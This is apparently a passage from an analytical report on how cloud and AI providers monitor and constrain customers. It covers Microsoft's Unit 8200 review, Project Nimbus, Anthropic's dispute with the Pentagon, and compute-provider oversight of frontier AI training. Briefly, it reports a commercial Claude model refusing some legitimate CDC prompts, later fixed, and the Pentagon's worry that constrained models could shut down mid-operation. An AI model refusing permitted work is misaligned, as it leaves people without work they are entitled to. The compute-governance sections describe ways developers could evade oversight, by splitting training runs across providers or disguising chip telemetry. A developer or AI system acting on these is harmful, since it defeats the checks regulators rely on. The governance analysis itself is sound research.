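A cloud company keeps the computer in its own building and rents it out over the internet. It automatically measures the customer's usage for billing, and it can end the service without recovering any equipment. This should put it in a much stronger position than IBM, which needed engineers in Moscow to find out what Intourist was doing. But cloud and AI companies have promised not to look at most of what would reveal a breach, and some governments have bargained for further protection.

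### What a provider forbids and what it can see

An acceptable-use policy is the part of a contract that lists what the customer may not do with the service. Most policies ban hacking, spam and illegal material. Microsoft (2025) says its terms prohibit customers from using its cloud and AI services to harm people or organizations, and require them to keep humans in charge of AI systems and control who has access to them. The terms also forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

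To bill correctly, a cloud provider has to record which services each account uses, how much data it stores and in which region, and how long its rented machines run. The provider usually logs sign-ins too, and its staff exchange emails with large customers about faults and new projects. These records show how much a customer is storing or computing, but seldom what the data is or what the customer wants it for.

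Providers could often answer that question by reading the customer's files, but they promise not to. A bank or hospital would be unlikely to rent storage from a company that looked through its records. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, Microsoft's president, Smith, called privacy a fundamental right and said it also has business value because customers have to trust the service. Some customers also encrypt their data and keep the keys, so the provider cannot read it.

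AI providers can see more of what their customers do, because each request passes through the provider's model and software can check it on the way. But a government may insist on running the model inside its own secure network, where the provider cannot see how it is used.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In early 2025, Microsoft employees and members of the public objected to reports that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and its AI services in the war in Gaza. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. In May it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of use.

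In the same statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. It also could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies provided under contract. The review therefore could not cover much of the ministry's computing and was weak evidence of compliance.

On 6 August the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit, had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform since 2022. Berger (2025) summarizes the findings in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*. Intelligence sources said the unit turned to Microsoft because its own computers could not hold the calls of an entire population. The system was reportedly designed to let analysts work through millions of calls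 a day. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, enough space for hundreds of millions of hours of phone calls.

Nine days after the article, Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consulting company. The reviewers read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open any of the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account, including records of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

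Microsoft presumably had many of these records in May, but they had not led the company to make an accusation. A bill for thousands of terabytes doesn't show whether a military is storing phone calls, drone video or backups, so the records could help confirm an accusation but meant little until somebody explained what the data was. Smith thanked the *Guardian* for its reporting and said some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

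### Where the data went

Microsoft disabled specific storage and AI services for the ministry but kept supplying others, including cybersecurity. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, it first told the ministry of its decision and gave officials a chance to show that they had used the disabled services within the terms. Microsoft could impose such a small penalty without losing the customer, and its employees and shareholders had been pressing it to act.

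The shutdown ended Unit 8200's use of those services, but there is no public evidence that it ended the surveillance. Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had expected the shutdown, backed up its data and lost no operational capability. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but their claim is plausible because storage is easy to replace and the unit had seven weeks' warning between the article and the shutdown. Copying 11,500 terabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes about eleven days. The *Guardian* reported that the unit planned to move the calls to Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft's summary also mentions reports of a planned move to a competitor.

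Both p and L in the earlier inequality were low. The surveillance had reportedly run for about three years before Microsoft acted, and the loss lasted at most as long as it took to set up the same system elsewhere. Microsoft did achieve something narrower by ending its own involvement.

The summary, published in 2026, announced five changes. Microsoft is strengthening its review of national security contracts before it signs them. It is re-examining how it oversees employees who hold security clearances in some foreign countries. It will periodically review how its policies apply as projects and political circumstances change. It will give employees more guidance on acceptable use and has given them a new channel for reporting suspected misuse, anonymously if they choose.

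These changes are mostly meant to get Microsoft's own staff to share what they already know. None of them lets the company read what a customer stores. Staff knowledge could help, since an engineer who helps a customer design a storage system may learn what it is for. But an engineer with a security clearance may be legally barred from telling head office, so the review of clearances may matter more than it appears to.

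Berger argues that companies like Microsoft have become an important check on surveillance because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies, especially in wartime. But he finds it unclear which services a company should cut off, since an intelligence unit also uses Word and Excel, and he warns that security agencies may stop relying on private companies, particularly foreign ones, if cut-offs become common. Other exporters have faced the same problem, but a cloud customer can often leave within weeks, while an air force may need decades to replace its fighters.

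### Project Nimbus

Israel had reportedly already protected itself against a cut-off in a larger contract, Project Nimbus. Google and Amazon won the contract, worth about $1.2 billion, in 2021 to supply cloud services to Israel's ministries and security agencies. In October 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that, according to leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, the two companies may not suspend Israel's access or restrict its use of the services, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. A company that did so would face financial penalties. The government may reportedly use the services as it likes provided it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

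Google had said before the leak that ministries using Nimbus must follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy. Both accounts could be true, because a contract can prohibit a use and also bar the provider from ending the service to enforce that prohibition. If the reports are right, better monitoring would give Google and Amazon very little leverage, because the contract they signed doesn't let them end the service over a violation.

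The documents also reportedly described a secret signal. If a foreign court ordered one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel, the company would pay Israel a sum based on the telephone code of the court's country. A payment of 1,000 shekels would indicate the United States, whose code is +1. Google said it was categorically wrong to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations, and Amazon denied having any process for getting around confidentiality duties under binding orders. These denials address the alleged signal more directly than the accusation about suspension.

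Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus, and the *Guardian*'s sources said its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands. A large customer can therefore favour providers that impose fewer conditions, much as a country seeking a reprocessing plant once looked for the least demanding exporter.

### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic, an American company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to keep two safety conditions in its dealings with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

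The terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

Anthropic had no way to enforce either prohibition. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy as a "purely contractual limit" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). After Anthropic delivered a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down, whereas Microsoft could at least examine its own bills. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov only gave each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic could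 not see.

A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which builds the limit into the product and removes the need for an inspector. The American task force on the Intourist sale had considered a similar measure, disabling floating-point arithmetic. But a model may also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this, and the court record contains no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

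In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

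On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department or its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do any business with it. The Pentagon formally applied the label on 3 March.

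Anthropic told the court that, if the measures stood, it could lose half or more of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the label. In Emerson's terms, the Pentagon had far more power over Anthropic than Anthropic had over the Pentagon, and it used that power to attack the condition.

### The Pentagon's case

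The Pentagon mainly argued that the law and an elected government should decide how the military uses a tool, not the company that sells it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. The Pentagon has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On this view, it was defending a principle, because a military with dozens of software suppliers could not easily follow a separate set of usage rules from each one.

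A second argument concerned reliability during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its prohibitions, which could mean waiting on the phone during a missile attack. Michael also wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation, from media reports in the court record, as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

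Anthropic replied that it could not reach a deployed model and that the Pentagon tested every new version before using it. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. According to *Judge*, an Associated Press article (Huamani, 2026), the government's lawyers answered that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to examine the way it examines hardware. They have a point, because a test can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. But Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

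The Pentagon had a fair reason not to want to buy on Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier. The two sides went to court over whether the government could also punish a company for insisting on its terms.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in separate courts. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026) reported that the government then removed the labels covered by her order and allowed employees and contractors to keep using Claude.

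On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The first law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticizing it in public. She cited, among other reasons, an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal label, saying they were "very close" to a deal. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

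Anthropic could not see or switch off the military's use of its model. This helped it win this case, because a company without access to a deployed model could hardly sabotage it. But it also meant that Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon's good faith to follow its two prohibitions.

The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the second law, passed in 2018. On 8 April it refused to suspend the label while the case continued. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. However, they agreed to hear the case quickly.

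At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said it hardly mattered what Anthropic could do to the current model, because the Pentagon would soon need a new one. He said the AI of three months from now would be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). He was describing a form of supplier dependence, since Anthropic could not alter a deployed model but decided how to train the next one and whether to sell it.

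On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. The majority held that Anthropic's restrictions qualified despite its good intentions. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI regulation.

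Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling makes it risky for any American AI company to set safety conditions for the Pentagon, even conditions that its other customers accept.

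The rulings only partly conflict. The majority in Washington did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law, and Lin did not say that the Pentagon had to keep buying Claude. The judges disagreed mainly about why the government had acted. Lin saw punishment for public criticism, while the majority saw a response to a contract dispute. As a result, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic remains blocked.

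Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases.

### Replacing Claude

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcement, before the courts had ruled. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater". His remark is weak evidence about how those safeguards work, because he was criticizing a competitor that had just replaced his company. But if OpenAI's models also run where OpenAI cannot see the prompts, its conditions would be no easier to enforce than Anthropic's.

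By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of the switch from Anthropic's software, Michael said, according to MeriTalk. The deadline for removing the software was 29 September. He said OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were going onto classified networks with little disruption, though he had good reason to make the switch sound easy. In February the Pentagon had allowed six months for the switch, and it kept using Claude in the meantime. This suggests that losing Claude overnight would have hurt the Pentagon, but that it could find a substitute within the year.

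There is no sign that Anthropic's refusal changed how the Pentagon intends to use AI. The company would not drop its conditions and lost the Pentagon as a customer, which at least kept its future models out of uses it considered unsafe. The Pentagon said it had no interest in those uses, but it would not promise anything beyond obeying the law.

The government remained interested in Anthropic's newest model even after it lost patience with the company's terms. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed working together with senior White House officials. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted news reports from around that time that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model.

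## What a compute provider can see of AI development

Once Anthropic had delivered Claude to the Pentagon, it could not see how anyone used the model. Compute providers deal with AI developers earlier, while a model is still in training. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and many developers rent those chips. Researchers have therefore proposed that the companies that rent out the chips help oversee the developers.

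### Know-your-customer rules for chips

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who their customers are and who really owns the companies among them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a similar duty for cloud companies. It would apply only to customers buying enough computing to train a frontier model, meaning a highly capable model that could have dangerous abilities. They suggested an initial threshold of about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached. The provider would verify the customer's directors and owners, ask in general terms what the computing was for, watch for changes in use, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile defined by the government.

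Egan and Heim wanted to close a gap in American export controls, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent time on the same chips. They opposed a complete ban on renting. They thought renting gives the United States more control than selling, because nobody can recall an exported chip, while a provider knows how much computing each customer uses and can end that customer's access at any time.

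*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would store information about who used how much computing power. As verifiers, they would check that a customer's activity matched what it had told the regulator. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off developers that broke the rules. A provider could enforce a rule without verifying compliance itself, for example if a regulator learned of a breach from an informant and ordered the provider to cut the developer off.

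The plan works best when the provider is independent of the developer, but often it isn't. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warned that such providers have unusually strong reasons to collude in false reporting, since they profit from the developer's progress. The researchers suggested outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps direct inspections by the regulator.

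### What became of the American rules

Heim and colleagues used Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, as their case study. It required developers to tell the US government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations. It also called for cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained models on this scale. The order did not say how the government would check developers' reports, and Heim and colleagues proposed compute providers as the government's natural partners for this.

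President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January 2025, as Rahman and Tajdari note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). The customer-identity rule, which the Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024, never took effect. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) explains that the proposal also implemented a 2021 order on malicious cyber activity. It therefore did not depend entirely on Biden's order, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025.

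The proposed rule was much broader than what the researchers wanted. It would have made cloud companies verify every foreign customer, including those with no interest in AI. It would have affected businesses such as web hosts, and the industry group i2Coalition says in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members are small or medium-sized. Heim and colleagues acknowledged criticism that such broad checks would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and American competitiveness. They limited their own plan to the few customers who rent computing on the scale needed for a frontier model.

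In November 2026 the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls issued a rule that it said was meant to stop buyers from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use controlled chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries. A provider can comply only if it knows who ultimately owns its customers, so the rule brings back part of the 2023 proposal. But the rule applies based on the customer's nationality, so an American developer could train any model without triggering it.

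### Records that providers already keep

Heim and colleagues interviewed providers and read their privacy policies to find out what they record.

| Record | What it can reveal | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting the chips | Customers can fake much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing a customer can have done | Very hard for the customer to falsify |
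| Power use and network traffic across the cluster | Whether many chips are working on one job, and what kind of job | Customers can disguise it, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of individual chips | A finer picture of the kind of job | As above, and only some providers collect it |
| Code, data and model settings | What the customer is making | Providers do not normally look |

A regulator could learn a good deal from the first four kinds of record. If a customer keeps 10,000 linked chips steadily busy for three months and exchanges little data with the outside internet, it is probably training a large model. But the records would not show whether the model was meant for designing medicines or weapons, whether the developer had tested it for dangerous abilities, what the tests had found, or whether anybody had acted on the results. Testing mostly consists of running the model and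 usually takes far less computing than training it, so a developer that skipped its safety tests would receive almost the same bill as one that did them thoroughly.

Other suppliers' records have had this weakness, including the usage accounts planned for Intourist and the storage bills in Microsoft's inquiry into Unit 8200. Egan and Heim proposed that the provider ask what the computing is for, but conceded that the answer would be hard to verify.

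One possible remedy is confidential computing, which uses a sealed area of a chip to certify what code ran there without exposing the code or data. A developer might use it to prove that it had run a given test and what the result was. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose in working data centres. Even if the technique worked, the regulator would still have to decide whether the test was any good.

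### Recognizing a training run

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower problem of telling from the outside whether a chip is training a model, running a finished one or doing something else. Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari sampled nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and taught a program to recognize training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time and mistook 3.06 percent of other work for training. The readings reveal nothing about the customer's code or data. When the researchers disguised training in ways that were not in the examples the program had learned from, its accuracy fell, to 43 percent in the hardest case.

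Software supplies these readings, so whoever controls the machine could falsify them. This is a small problem for a cloud company checking a tenant, because the company controls the machine, but a serious one for a government checking a developer that owns its data centre. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. It also worked on models that were new to it. But they tested only one chip, with models much smaller than the largest ones. An inspector would also need physical access to the data centre and probably a permanent presence there.

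Other researchers have looked for checks that do not depend on recognizing every kind of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares a program that has learned from examples of training with methods that look for departures from the work an operator says it is doing. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) covers cases where an inspector can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it. The paper measures delays in calculation and memory access, which change when the chip is busy with something else.

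A test that is 98 percent accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when few jobs are training runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider checks 1,000 large jobs and ten of them are training runs. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, it would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 30 of the other 990, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. Checking again the next day would help only if the errors were random, and an unusual scientific program that resembles training one day will probably resemble it the next. Heim and colleagues worried about an error rate of 5 percent because each false alarm might mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggested asking the customer for an explanation first.

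The methods will also need regular updating. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a language model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Much of the computing goes into running the model, so this stage can look more like ordinary use than earlier stages do.

### Splitting a run of 10^26 operations

A provider doesn't need to recognize training to estimate how much computing a customer could have done. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and the developer manages to use 40 percent of that. The job takes

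10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 chips. Heim and colleagues give a figure of around 60,000 H100s for the same period, because they assume 34 percent utilization and, by implication, a lower peak speed. Either way, one provider hosting the whole run would find it hard to overlook.

Suppose the developer divides the work equally among three providers. Each sees about 10,700 chips and 3.3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the reporting threshold, and none sees the total. Egan and Heim compare this with "structuring", in which bank customers break up a large payment to stay below the amount a bank must report.

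The split would leave some traces, because chips working on the same model have to exchange results. Data would pass between the three clusters, and providers already meter the data that enters and leaves. The developer could instead use all 32,000 chips at one provider for a month and then move to the next. Each provider would still see only a third of the total computing, but it would see the full size of the cluster. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of computing as well as the amount.

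They also expected splitting a training run among providers to become impractical. Each new generation of models had needed about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were set just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the next generation's training among more than ten providers to stay below it, and few companies could supply even a tenth of the computing. This argument depends on better models continuing to need far more computing.

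### Frontier models below the threshold

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) undermines that assumption. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A model that took half that many would need about 16,000 of the chips in the example for 90 days. Its developer could rent them all from one provider under its own name, and a rule set at 10^26 would not require anyone to report the training run.

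The 10^26 threshold still matters even though Biden's order is no longer in force, because California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also uses it. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said relying on this threshold alone could miss some highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI's growing role in research to speed this up.

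Despite the disclosure, providers may still be able to see some AI development. "Most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more. An order for sixteen thousand chips is also still conspicuous. Developers further behind may pose the greater difficulty, because they can later use the better algorithms on smaller clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the same forum, argues that this is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. Inspectors have more clusters to find as the necessary size falls.

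### Shenzhen University's Amazon account

Small customers can also matter when a rule depends on who the customer is. In August 2024, Reuters reported on more than fifty tender documents that Chinese institutions had posted in public databases. One showed that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon cloud account that gave it access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. The United States had restricted exports of both chips to China. The university obtained the account through an intermediary company for an unspecified project.

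Journalists found this arrangement by reading the buyer's paperwork. Amazon ran the chips and could measure every hour of use, but those measurements would not have revealed that the intermediary was acting for a university. Amazon also had little reason to look, because American rules at the time covered exporting chips but not renting them. The company said it complied with the applicable laws.

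A threshold would not have caught the account either. At an assumed price of $10 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys fewer than 120 chip-days, about 1/25,000 of the run in the example. The November 2026 rule might also miss a similar account, because it applies only to "significant" computing. That may be sensible, since nobody can train a frontier model with so little. But Reuters found at least eleven Chinese institutions seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. A provider that knows only the intermediaries cannot tell whether several small accounts serve the same user.

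### Lower thresholds and pooled reports

Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that rules for large developers start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the earlier figure. The European Union's AI Act already uses this threshold. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. At this threshold, all three providers in the example would have a reportable customer, and the developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the limit.

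The drawback of a lower threshold is that more developers come under scrutiny. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which predates Anthropic's disclosure, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10^26. Under Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements, a provider would collect the home addresses, nationalities and identity numbers of a customer's key staff and owners. With a lower threshold, providers would hold these details on more people whose models pose no unusual danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a threshold only to select models for closer examination, and combining it with other measures. McCandlish also wants rules to take into account what a model can do, but a provider cannot learn this from its billing records.

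Pooling reports would deal with splitting more directly. If the three providers in the example reported their large customers to one office, the office could add up the 10^26 operations. Even if every usage record was accurate, identity checks would be essential to show that the three accounts belonged to one developer. The total still wouldn't prove that the developer had done one large training run, because the same chips could have trained dozens of small models. Heim and colleagues propose that the developer declare what it did and the providers check the declaration against their records.

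Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict providers from sharing this information with each other, and they ask the government for guidance. Caution is reasonable because Google, Microsoft and Amazon also make AI models. A shared list would show them how much computing a rival was using, which AI companies usually keep secret. McCandlish acknowledged that even Anthropic's limited disclosure had a competitive downside.

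Reporting only to a government office would keep the figures from competitors, but foreign customers might object. The European Union's top court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would share some information with the US government.

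### Access to the developer's own records

A government could also ask for the developer's internal records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log each job's chip-hours and details such as its purpose, user and model, and publish how they divide their computing. In one of its illustrations, research to make models more capable takes 66 percent of a company's computing in normal times and 20 percent during an agreed slowdown. A provider could not check this division from power and traffic, because research on capabilities and research on safety can both involve training models.

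Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a developer's total computing, one with 100,000 chips could misreport the work of 6,000. In the earlier example, about 3,200 chips would be enough for a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days.

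Records this detailed would expose trade secrets and could identify individual users. Governments might also use the records for other purposes. Heim and colleagues cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and American surveillance orders that compelled Microsoft to give access to at least 42,000 accounts in 2022. Foreign customers might avoid providers in any country that demanded such access.

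Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, publishes figures on how the company divides its computing. It also announces a plan to place evaluators from several independent, non-governmental organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could find out whether Anthropic had run its safety tests and what it did about the results. But this access is voluntary, and the evaluators could stay only with the permission of the company they were checking.

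## Whether compute suppliers can make AI developers accept safety conditions

Suppose a cloud company learned from a regulator or an informant that an AI developer, one of its large customers, was skipping its safety tests. The cloud company's ability to make the developer run them would depend on how much each would lose if the computing stopped. Governments that control chip exports have separate leverage over foreign buyers, and have already attached many conditions to these exports.

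### What a cut-off would cost each side

Anthropic had to disclose how much it depends on its suppliers before selling shares to the public in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company's amended filing of 10 November listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum commitments at $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity.

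The commitments make it expensive for Anthropic to leave a cloud company, but they do not compensate a cloud company that cuts Anthropic off. Sean explains that Anthropic pays only as the supplier delivers the capacity. If Amazon delivered its $110 billion of capacity evenly over ten years (a hypothetical schedule), suspending Anthropic for three months would put about $2.75 billion of Amazon's revenue at risk.

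The cloud companies also own parts of the developers on which they would enforce safety conditions. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all made "significant" investments in Anthropic and buy its models (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Microsoft has even closer financial ties to OpenAI. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, then worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A suspension that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would have cost Microsoft $13.5 billion on paper, in addition to any lost sales.

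A chip shortage would make a cloud company's threat to withdraw chips more believable, because the company could rent them to someone else or use them for its own AI products. It would also make it harder for the developer to find a substitute. If chips were plentiful, the cloud company would lose more by carrying out the threat and the developer would lose less. The cloud company's leverage could therefore disappear within a few years even if its contracts stayed the same.

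### Moving a training run

Copying a partly trained model to another cloud is quick. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, might need 16 bytes for each one, including the extra data needed to resume training. That comes to 16 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second can copy in about 21 minutes. Copying the training data might take several more hours.

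Finding enough chips would probably take much longer. The run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example needed about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and few suppliers have that many idle. A developer that uses several clouds could divert chips from running its finished models, but its customers would get slower service or none. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that those customers can leave at any time.

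The new chips may also need different software. Anthropic has prepared for this by building a system that assigns work to four families of chips, made by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Forlini quotes the company as saying this took "years of significant investment". Moving a half-finished training run to another family is still likely to be harder than moving everyday work, because small differences in arithmetic can affect training.

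Anthropic has also spread its purchases across suppliers. Besides buying from the three large cloud providers, it has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. Each of these four suppliers accounts for less than a seventh of its total commitments, though many of the deals start years from now and its current computing may be more concentrated. It is also setting up data centres that it will lease from partners. Its largest infrastructure partner in 2026 is Broadcom, which helps Google develop its AI chips, so Anthropic may still depend on Google's technology.

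A single cloud company could delay a developer of Anthropic's size but would struggle to stop it. A start-up that rents all its computing power from one provider is much more vulnerable to this pressure, but it is also less likely to be training the most capable models.

### A cloud company as the judge of safety

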